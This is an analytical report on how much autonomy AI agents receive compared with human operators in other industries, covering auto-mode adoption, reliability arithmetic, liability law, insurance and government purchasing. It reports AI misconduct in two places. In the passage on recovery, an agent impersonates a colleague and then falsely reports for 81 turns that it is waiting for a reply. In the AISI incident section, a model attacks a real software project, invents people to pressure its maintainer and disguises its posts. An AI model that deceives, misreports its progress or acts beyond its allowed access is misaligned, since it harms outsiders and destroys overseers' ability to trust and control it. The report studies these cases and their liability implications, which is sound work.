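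Users at business customers that adopted auto mode delivered about 25% more code changes, though part of that difference may be because more productive teams adopted it first. If the figure is even roughly right, approving each action substantially reduces output and, judging by the experiment, adds very little safety.

This is strong evidence against having people approve many small steps, but much weaker evidence against other kinds of human supervision. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people exercise real authority when they face a few decisions that matter to them. A travel clerk who approves one complete itinerary is more likely to notice a wrong date than one who approves forty separate searches and clicks.

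### Do agents work on Sundays?

Business spending data appear to show much less autonomy than one would expect from the talk about agents. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026), an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, analyzed the company's records. Sunday's share of the tokens that businesses used fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. If agents worked around the clock without direction, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity, and the weekend's share would be growing. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

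A reader of the article objected that work arrives on weekdays. A customer service agent that closed every ticket without human help would still be busiest from Monday to Friday, because that is when customers write. The weekday pattern therefore cannot show whether people or AI agents are doing the work.

Arithmetic supports this objection. If autonomous use were spread evenly across the week, 14.3% of its tokens would fall on Sunday. If human-directed use also followed the weekly pattern of card transactions, the overall Sunday share of 9.8% in late 2025 would mean that about 42% of use was autonomous, and the 6.3% share the following summer would mean that none was. Autonomous use is very unlikely to have disappeared while Claude Code users were switching off permission checks. The Sunday share more probably fell because many early customers were enthusiasts who worked on weekends, and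 ordinary offices joined them later.

Weekend use could also have grown while its share fell. If total use tripled over those months, Sunday use would have nearly doubled. Kharazian's data are good evidence against the strongest claims about software factories that run day and night, since such factories would not need to slow down on Sunday. The data provide little evidence about agents that start when an employee arrives and then work unsupervised for three hours.

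### How many firms use AI at all?

Surveys of the wider economy mostly ask whether people use AI, not how much they let it decide. Their results still put an upper limit on how many people and firms grant AI any autonomy, since those who don't use it grant it none. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026).

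In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), executives at only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. For most firms, then, the choice between a bounded system and an autonomous agent is still hypothetical or concerns a small part of the business. Agent use is also concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.

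### Slow organizations or a temporary lag?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But a travel company that buys an excellent booking agent still has to connect it to old accounting software, rewrite its refund procedures and persuade its staff to trust it, and a better model does little to speed up any of this.

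They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones. This would help explain why programmers were the first to delegate so much, since they can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic similarly says that checking an agent's work in law, medicine and finance may take considerable effort, so trust could grow more slowly there.

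AT&T may be an example of how large organizations grant autonomy to agents. According to another reader of Kharazian's article, the company uses nearly 500 agent workflows, each of which started under human oversight and gains autonomy only once its accuracy passes the mid-to-high 90s. Such a company can add agents much faster than it adds agents it trusts to work alone.

A competing interpretation is that people's use of AI merely lags behind its capability and will catch up. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that existing models could already handle more work than people gave them. Inside Anthropic, users' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while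 Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In a 2026 Anthropic survey of Claude users, respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than it was doing according to the company's usage data, though frequent users were overrepresented.

Some of this evidence is weak, since the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. Most of it also fits both readings, because slow organizations would produce the same gap between what AI can do and what people let it do. The two sides disagree about how long the gap will last. If procedures and trust take decades to change, supporters of bounded systems have time to improve their designs. If the gap is just delayed adoption, competition could close it in a few years, and today's reliance on human supervision would mostly reflect habit.

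The switch to auto mode shows how fast autonomy can spread. Anthropic made auto mode the default, and within weeks a large group of programmers no longer approved each action unless they asked to. Anthropic could do this because individual programmers don't need anyone's permission to accept a new default. For its large corporate customers, it kept auto mode optional at first so that administrators had time to review the change.

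## Which industries kept human operators, and why?

Elevator passengers took about fifty years to get used to riding without an operator, much longer than Claude Code users took to accept automation. Airlines still put two pilots in every cockpit, although some airliners have been able to land themselves since 1965.

| Industry | When machines could do the work | What happened to the operators | What mattered most |
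|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger elevators | 1900 in simple form, about 1950 in busy buildings | Nearly all gone by the 1970s | Automatic doors, wages, a strike, riders' trust |
| Metros | 1983 | Absent from many new lines, still on most old ones | Cost of conversion, unions, more frequent trains |
| Airliners | Automatic landing in 1965, but not yet every emergency | Crews shrank to two pilots and stayed there | Rare emergencies, regulation, unions |
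| Stock trading | 1970s | Stopped handling most individual trades by the 2000s | Speed |
| Radiology | 2022, for healthy chest X-rays only | Still in demand | Range of the job, regulation, demand for scans |
| Robotaxis | 2020, in part of Phoenix | No driver in the car, but remote staff | Wages, safety record, state permits |

### Elevators and metros

WFDD's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* dates the driverless elevator to 1900 and recounts that people hated it and walked out to look for the operator when they saw nobody at the controls. Stephen Nichols, an engineer at the elevator company Otis quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in a Dallas office building. The accounts probably differ because a simple push-button elevator could serve a quiet building long before one could handle the crowds in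 an office tower.

A 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators brought the city to a halt and gave building owners a strong reason to do without them. Automatic doors arrived just three years later, so it is hard to tell whether the strike or the doors mattered more. Riders also needed reassurance, and Waymo's *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream* credits design features such as a telephone for calling a person outside the elevator for help.

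Metros have kept drivers on some lines but not others. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since 1968, with a member of staff in the cab to work the doors. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. In Paris, Line 14 has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, and the city converted Line 1, its oldest, by the end of 2012. Most other Paris lines still have drivers. A new line can include platform doors and automatic signaling from the start, but converting an old one requires new equipment at every station and an agreement with the drivers' unions.

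A driver's wage is small per passenger on a train carrying several hundred people, so saving wages alone would hardly justify rebuilding a line. Automation also allowed Paris to run trains more often, cutting the shortest gap on Line 1 from 105 to 85 seconds. During the 2019–20 transport strike, the driverless Lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the network shut down.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

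Aviation has removed operators before. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment replaced the first three, and most airliners designed since the 1980s need only the pilots. Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations.

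Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed for the European Union's aviation regulator the idea of having one pilot fly alone while the other rests. The pilot flying would be alone for two to two and a half hours, strapped in and unable to use the toilet. The resting pilot might think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, even if woken for an emergency such as an engine fire. A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated, and existing sensors are less reliable. In one simulator session, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned.

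The regulator, EASA, concluded that with current cockpits nobody can adequately show that the arrangement is as safe as two pilots. This is weaker than a finding that it is dangerous. The experiments were small, and manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of some planned systems. But anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to prove that it is safe, so the lack of proof is enough to keep the second pilot. EASA wants the value of new cockpit technology demonstrated on two-pilot flights first. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency expects no decision on new rules until the end of the decade. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without regulators' support, advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may remain research for years.

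In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restored the requirement for a second pilot in some Cessna Citation business jets by withdrawing exemptions that had let one pilot fly them. The agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' training rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Aviation groups have asked for the data behind the decision (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Since poor training was part of the problem, the case provides little evidence about how safe a well-trained pilot would be alone.

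Unions are also resisting cutting the number of pilots. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 press release from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), announces that cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers have joined the pilots' campaign. According to the release, manufacturers are still proposing one-pilot cruising, with the backing of some airlines.

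In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen doubts that pilots make flying safer overall, because human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. But accident statistics leave out the flights on which a pilot dealt with a failure and landed safely, so pilots could cause most of the accidents that still happen and prevent many more than they cause.

### What does the second pilot cost?

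According to the FAA's *Aircraft Operating Costs*, a cockpit crew at a US passenger airline cost an average of $1,396 per block hour (an hour of taxiing or flying) in the year to June 2023. That was 24% of the $5,799 it cost to operate the aircraft, and about 12% of the $11,515 that large airlines spent per hour on everything, including ground staff and ticket sales.

The second pilot therefore costs about $700 an hour, or 6% of the total. On a two-hour flight with 150 passengers, that comes to about $9 each, which many passengers would gladly pay.

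An airline may see the same figure differently, because US airlines' operating profit was only about 4% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to BTS, the federal transport statistics agency. An airline that halved its cockpit crews and kept the savings could more than double its profit until competitors did the same and fares fell. Crews are also the largest item in the cost of operating an aircraft, with pilots and flight attendants together making up 35% in 2024, according to Airlines for America's *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025). Without a legal minimum, some airline would probably try flying with one pilot.

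The current proposal would save less, because it applies only to the cruise phase. It is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which often carry three or four. Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit unless Europe also relaxes its limits on pilots' working hours, and airlines would have to pay for new automation and training.

The break-even rule for human checks gives a rough idea of what a second pilot is worth. Suppose a crash kills 150 people and society values each life at $13 million, close to the figure US transport officials use. Including the aircraft, the loss is about $2 billion. At $700 an hour, second pilots are worth paying for if they prevent at least one such crash every 2.9 million hours. US passenger airlines flew 19.6 million block hours in the FAA's sample year, so second pilots would have to prevent about seven crashes a year to justify their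 cost.

The airline industry has few crashes, but that record comes from flights with two pilots. Rutten and colleagues estimate the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If that means per flight hour, as it usually does in aviation medicine, and every flight had only one pilot, that pilot would be incapacitated on about 20 flights a year, though younger pilots would lower the number. A reliable system for landing without a pilot would save many of those flights, and would also remove much of the economic case for the second pilot.

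### Trading and the Knight Capital loss

Stock exchanges, by contrast, automated trading. Toronto's exchange introduced computerized trading in 1977, and over the next three decades most trading elsewhere moved from trading floors to computers. High-frequency traders now compete over millionths of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each order would miss nearly every trade.

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. Old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven, which made it worse. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. It needed emergency funding within days, and a competitor took it over the following year.

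Branwen argues that no high-frequency firm could stay profitable with many people in its decision process, so when something fails, people struggle to find the cause before the losses grow. The industry still did not go back to having people approve trades. US regulators fined Knight for lacking adequate automatic limits, and exchanges now pause trading in a stock for a few minutes if its price moves too far. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so software that halted all trading after a $5 million loss would have stopped it after half a minute. People keep control by setting the limits in advance and deciding when to restart trading.

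### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses many AI tools, had increased its radiology staff by 55%.

Radiology has kept human operators partly because radiologists do much more than read scans. They also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss findings with other doctors and guide needles during biopsies. Many AI products look for only one or a few problems on one type of image. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, which creates more work.

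In 2022 Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays on its own and leaves the rest to radiologists. Other professions may also hand easy cases to machines first. But even where an AI matches doctors in diagnostic trials, hospitals need regulators' permission to let it work alone, and someone has to accept liability for its mistakes.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

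Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By September 2026 it was operating in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

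*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September in California alone, about 51,000 a day. Nearly half its miles there carried no passenger. Waymo still pays for electricity and wear on those miles, but it would pay much more if every car had a paid driver.

In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers on similar roads. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the distance is too short to conclude much about deaths alone. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect them to cause fewer than one over the distance studied.

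A car can still request help from a remote worker when its software cannot determine, for example, whether a lane is closed. The worker answers the question or suggests a path while the software continues to drive. Stumpf (2026) notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the expansion will require more remote operators. If one worker could support 40 cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need 500 workers on duty instead of 20,000 drivers.

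This saving depends on the cars not all needing help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. So many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at dark intersections that the remote staff fell behind, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. A company that assigns one clerk to hundreds of booking agents could have the same problem when a storm cancels every flight in a region.

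A single accident can also end a service. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators thought the company had withheld information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

### What separates the two groups

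The ability to stop may be the most important difference between the industries that removed operators and those that kept them. An elevator, a train or a taxi can usually stop when something goes wrong, but an airliner has to keep flying until someone lands it. A closed environment also makes an operator easier to remove. An elevator moves in a shaft, and platform doors keep people off a metro track. This may matter less, however, since robotaxis run without drivers on public streets, while airliners still have pilots in closely controlled airspace.

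Removing people makes a system faster only where they cause a delay. Pilots are expensive, but a second pilot doesn't slow an airplane down, so Amdahl's law is not a reason for airlines to remove pilots.

Knight's loss shows that an expensive failure does not by itself keep people in the loop. Who suffers the loss probably matters more. Knight's shareholders bore most of its loss, but an airline's mistakes can kill its passengers, which is why governments set a minimum crew.

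The operator's share of the cost helps explain why taxis went driverless while airliners kept their pilots. A taxi driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two trips an hour adds $10 to the cost of each trip, which one or two passengers usually pay. A pilot costs far more per hour, but 150 passengers share the expense. Metros are an exception, because their drivers cost little per passenger but Paris still removed them from some lines for other benefits.

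### Do offices and laboratories follow the pattern?

Most office work is more like driving a taxi than flying an airliner. An agent can usually stop and leave a draft unfinished without hurting anyone, and no regulator requires a minimum number of staff to book a hotel. Human labor is also a large share of the cost. Wang and colleagues tested an agent that cost $2.39 per task. If a person spent fifteen minutes reviewing each task at $50 an hour, the review would make up 84% of the total cost.

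Human operators' share of total costs grows as AI gets cheaper. An airline still has to buy fuel and aircraft however good its autopilot becomes, so pilots remain a modest part of its budget. But a company that processes invoices with AI may eventually spend almost nothing except on the people who check the work, which makes their jobs the obvious place to save money.

A clerk who spends a minute approving a €900 trip adds 50 cents, which hardly changes the price. Human attention can also be a small part of the cost of laboratory work, as it is in aviation. If an experiment uses $10,000 of materials and machine time, an hour of a chemist's attention at $50 adds half a percent. If the experiment is a $1 simulation, that hour costs fifty times as much as the experiment. Human approval is therefore most likely to survive where each decision commits a lot of money or could injure someone, and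 least likely where software makes thousands of cheap decisions.

These predictions rest on famous cases, which are not a random sample. For instance, Waymo's list of once-controversial automation starts with elevators and contains only successes. Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports that the economist James Bessen examined the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, elevator operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared for different reasons, as telegraph operators did when their technology became obsolete.

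Elevators are therefore an extreme case, but Bessen's count may understate how much people have handed over to machines. An occupation stays on the list as long as anyone still does it, even if machines now make most of the decisions. For example, airline pilots kept their jobs while autopilots took over most of the flying.

Which industries count as having kept their operators also depends on the year. In 1940, elevators would have been a good example, forty years after driverless elevators appeared.

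## Do reliability, liability and insurance favor bounded systems?

An elevator repeats the same short trip all day, whereas an AI agent may need a hundred different steps for one job, and a single bad step can spoil the result. As noted earlier, 99% reliability per step gives only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, if errors are independent. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. In general, *N* steps with reliability *p* all succeed with probability p^N, so the longest job an agent can finish with probability *s* has

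N = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from this relationship that a gain that looks small on a test of single steps can make much longer jobs feasible. Researchers often quote the length of task that an agent completes half the time. But by the arithmetic in the last column, a company that needs 99% success can trust the same agent only with jobs about a seventieth as long.

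### When recovery changes the arithmetic

An agent that books the wrong night may notice and cancel, but the formula treats every error as fatal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates the effect of recovery with a simple model in which a job is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean job has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing. With no recovery, about 11% of jobs avoid failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing a contaminated job, about 60% do.

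Recovery depends on something noticing the error. The same study examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence of the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, and an AI model annotated the runs. In one run from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

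Trying to recover from a failure can also cause harm. If an airline's confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may buy a second ticket. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites one benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request had a unique identifier, an ordinary software engineering technique that needs no human approval.

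Errors are not independent in practice either. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ran ten models through 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, above the roughly 34% expected if errors were independent. But one model, Qwen3 30B, fell to 22.2% when 33% was expected, probably because it persisted in its mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

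This is a reason to use checkpoints, though a person doesn't have to do the checking. A test, a second model or a clerk can each raise the chance of recovering from an error. Human checks are sometimes weaker than automated ones, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Agents also fail at steps they are clearly able to do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

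The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistent, they passed an average of 86% of the families, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The exam exaggerates everyday error rates because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. It also tests single answers, not agents at work. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on images than on text. A booking agent that works from screenshots of airline websites would depend on reading images correctly, while one that receives fares as text could avoid much of the problem.

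The cost of the remaining errors determines whether an accuracy threshold like AT&T's is high enough to let an agent work alone. At 97% accuracy, a company that arranges 10,000 trips a month would get 300 of them wrong, which would cost $15,000 if each mistake costs $50. Having a clerk spend a minute checking each booking costs $5,000, so the clerk is worth paying if they catch more than a third of the mistakes. If customers pay for the mistakes instead, the company has much less reason to keep the clerk.

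### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

An AI system owns nothing and a court cannot order it to pay, so when it causes harm, the loss falls on the victim, the company using the system, the system's developer or an insurer. Three bodies of law largely determine which of them bears the loss.

Agency law makes a principal answerable for what an agent does with the principal's authority. Software is not a legal agent, but the result is similar because courts generally treat it as an instrument of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. A company whose AI agent buys 40 nonrefundable airline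 tickets for the wrong week will therefore usually have to pay for them.

**Negligence law** requires a victim to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. The best-known AI case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

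The ruling does not bind other courts, but it counts against the idea that liability will favor bounded systems. The airline had to pay even though its chatbot only gave information and Moffatt made the choice and bought the ticket himself.

**Product liability** often makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, while negligence makes it pay only if it was careless. The two rules give companies different incentives. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million accident, and a reviewer who costs $8,000 a year would lower the chance to 0.9%. If the company must pay for every accident, the reviewer saves it $1,000 a year on average and is not worth hiring. If the company pays only when it was careless, and a court would accept the reviewer as proof of care, the reviewer saves it $10,000 a year and is worth hiring, even though the public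 is only slightly safer.

Negligence liability can thus encourage human supervision even where it does little good, as long as courts don't look closely at how well it works. Strict liability encourages whatever reduces harm at the lowest cost, which may be a better AI model instead of human supervision.

Contracts can shift the loss again. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Such terms make autonomy cheaper for the seller but more expensive for the buyer, who may then insist on approving large transactions.

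### Who would have paid for the AISI incident?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with AI agents on a simulated network, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* says that some agents also acted on the real internet. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, and edited its own earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

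AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise, and discovered the attack when its general security systems flagged unusual traffic.

If the maintainer had accepted the code and companies had lost money, AISI would have been the most obvious defendant, because it chose the task, allowed internet access and ran the test without live monitoring. The dispute would have depended on whether this was reasonable care, and experts disagree. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects, "You just don't test without monitoring." Another expert, Hobbhahn, calls the experiment reasonable practice but agrees that purpose-built monitoring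 should have been running. AISI could also have argued that nobody foresaw an agent deceiving real people without being asked to.

A claim against Anthropic would have been harder, because AISI had disabled the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public models and the version it tested was not on sale. A victim could still have argued that the model itself was defective. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The model also often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated.

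The victims might well have recovered nothing from either. English courts rarely compensate for purely financial loss caused by negligence, and much of the damage from bad software is financial. Victims elsewhere would have faced other rules.

A similar case could now be easier to win, because operators can no longer call this behavior unforeseeable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models did gain access to outsiders' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An outside partner had built those tests, so it could also be a defendant.

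The incident partly supports bounded systems, because a person stopped the attack by reviewing a proposed change before it took effect. But that person worked on the target project, so AISI benefited from a human check it had not paid for. Unless liability makes operators pay for such checks, they can run agents more cheaply by leaving other people to catch the mistakes. AISI's own remedy is mostly tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring that can block actions, neither of which requires a person to approve each step.

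### What European law adds to the price

EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. ActuIA explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A travel company would owe nothing under the directive if its agent booked a hotel for the wrong night, but it might have to pay if the agent deleted a customer's family photographs.

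The directive therefore makes autonomy only slightly more expensive in most office work, but adds more to its cost in medicine, vehicles and the home. It applies to tools as well as autonomous agents, since a defective diagnostic tool can also injure a patient. If a system is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the directive lets a court presume one when a defect is likely. Companies will be able to defend themselves more easily if they keep good records of what an agent did and who approved it.

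A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Calls for new liability rules have grown since the testing incidents, and Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the debate now includes harm done before a product reaches the market. The European Parliament is divided, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that this includes the groups that usually support the Commission's president.

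Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But for most of these systems, the article does not require a person to approve each action, and it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The article does not apply to lower-risk uses such as booking hotels.

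The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Other parts of the Act have gone ahead, with enforcement and new transparency rules starting on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Act therefore does not penalize developers of hiring agents for weak supervision before December 2027.

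An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, already gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that only supplied scores to banks. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority, so a lender cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

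### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn uncertain liability into a price that a company can compare with the cost of supervision. The company with 10,000 trips a month spends $60,000 a year on one-minute approvals by clerks. Dropping those approvals saves money if insuring an unsupervised agent costs $20,000 a year more than insuring a supervised one, but not if it costs $100,000 more.

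So far, many insurers have preferred to exclude AI risks rather than price them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some business policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. These exclusions make AI riskier to use, but they don't distinguish between an agent that pays invoices unsupervised and a chatbot that drafts letters for a clerk, so a company that loses its cover either way gains no insurance advantage by choosing the bounded system.

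Insurers worry most about many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 140. If every company uses the same model and a fault would affect them all, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. It has to charge for the capital needed to cover that loss, or refuse to insure the companies.

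Human approval could help here even if each clerk catches only some errors, because clerks at different companies don't all fail on the same day. A spending limit that stops the agent would also help and cost less.

A few insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has offered policies against poor AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays out when a system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might trigger a payout. Another firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits of AI agents.

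Such policies could favor either design. Insurers that set premiums by measured error rates will charge less for supervised systems if supervision reduces errors. But it is easier to test an agent ten thousand times than to measure how well a person reviews its work, so insurers may come to understand the risks of autonomous agents better than those of supervised ones. The specialist market is young, and few insurers have enough claims data to price either design accurately.

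### What governments demand as buyers

Governments can require human supervision of the AI they buy and use without regulating anyone else. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions sort systems into four levels by impact. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where a decision could have lasting effects on someone's health, rights or livelihood. A company selling software to the government for such cases has to offer a bounded version, however good its agent is.

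The US government's civilian rules are looser. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and provide appropriate human oversight, and to stop using systems that do not comply. Agencies can grant waivers. A companion memorandum covers purchasing. (Military buyers have different priorities, and the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons.)

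These rules discourage autonomy more predictably than liability does, because a supplier knows before bidding whether a person must make the decision. They also give developers of bounded systems a guaranteed market. But they cover only the government's own decisions, so a travel company has no reason to follow them unless the government is its customer.

### When liability pushes people out

Where AI makes fewer mistakes than people, the same legal pressure favors autonomy. Suppose an AI working alone misdiagnoses 20 patients in a thousand, and doctors who review its work raise that to 30 by overruling correct answers. If each misdiagnosis costs the hospital $100,000, their review adds $1 million in claims on top of their salaries. In driving, actual claims also favor autonomy. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for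 human drivers over the same distance.

Courts might even find it negligent to rely on a person instead of a machine. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau extended this reasoning to medicine, arguing that once machines diagnose better than doctors, malpractice law will push hospitals to use them and eventually to stop paying doctors for the same work. They considered this dangerous, partly because later systems would have fewer human diagnoses to learn from, and proposed changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

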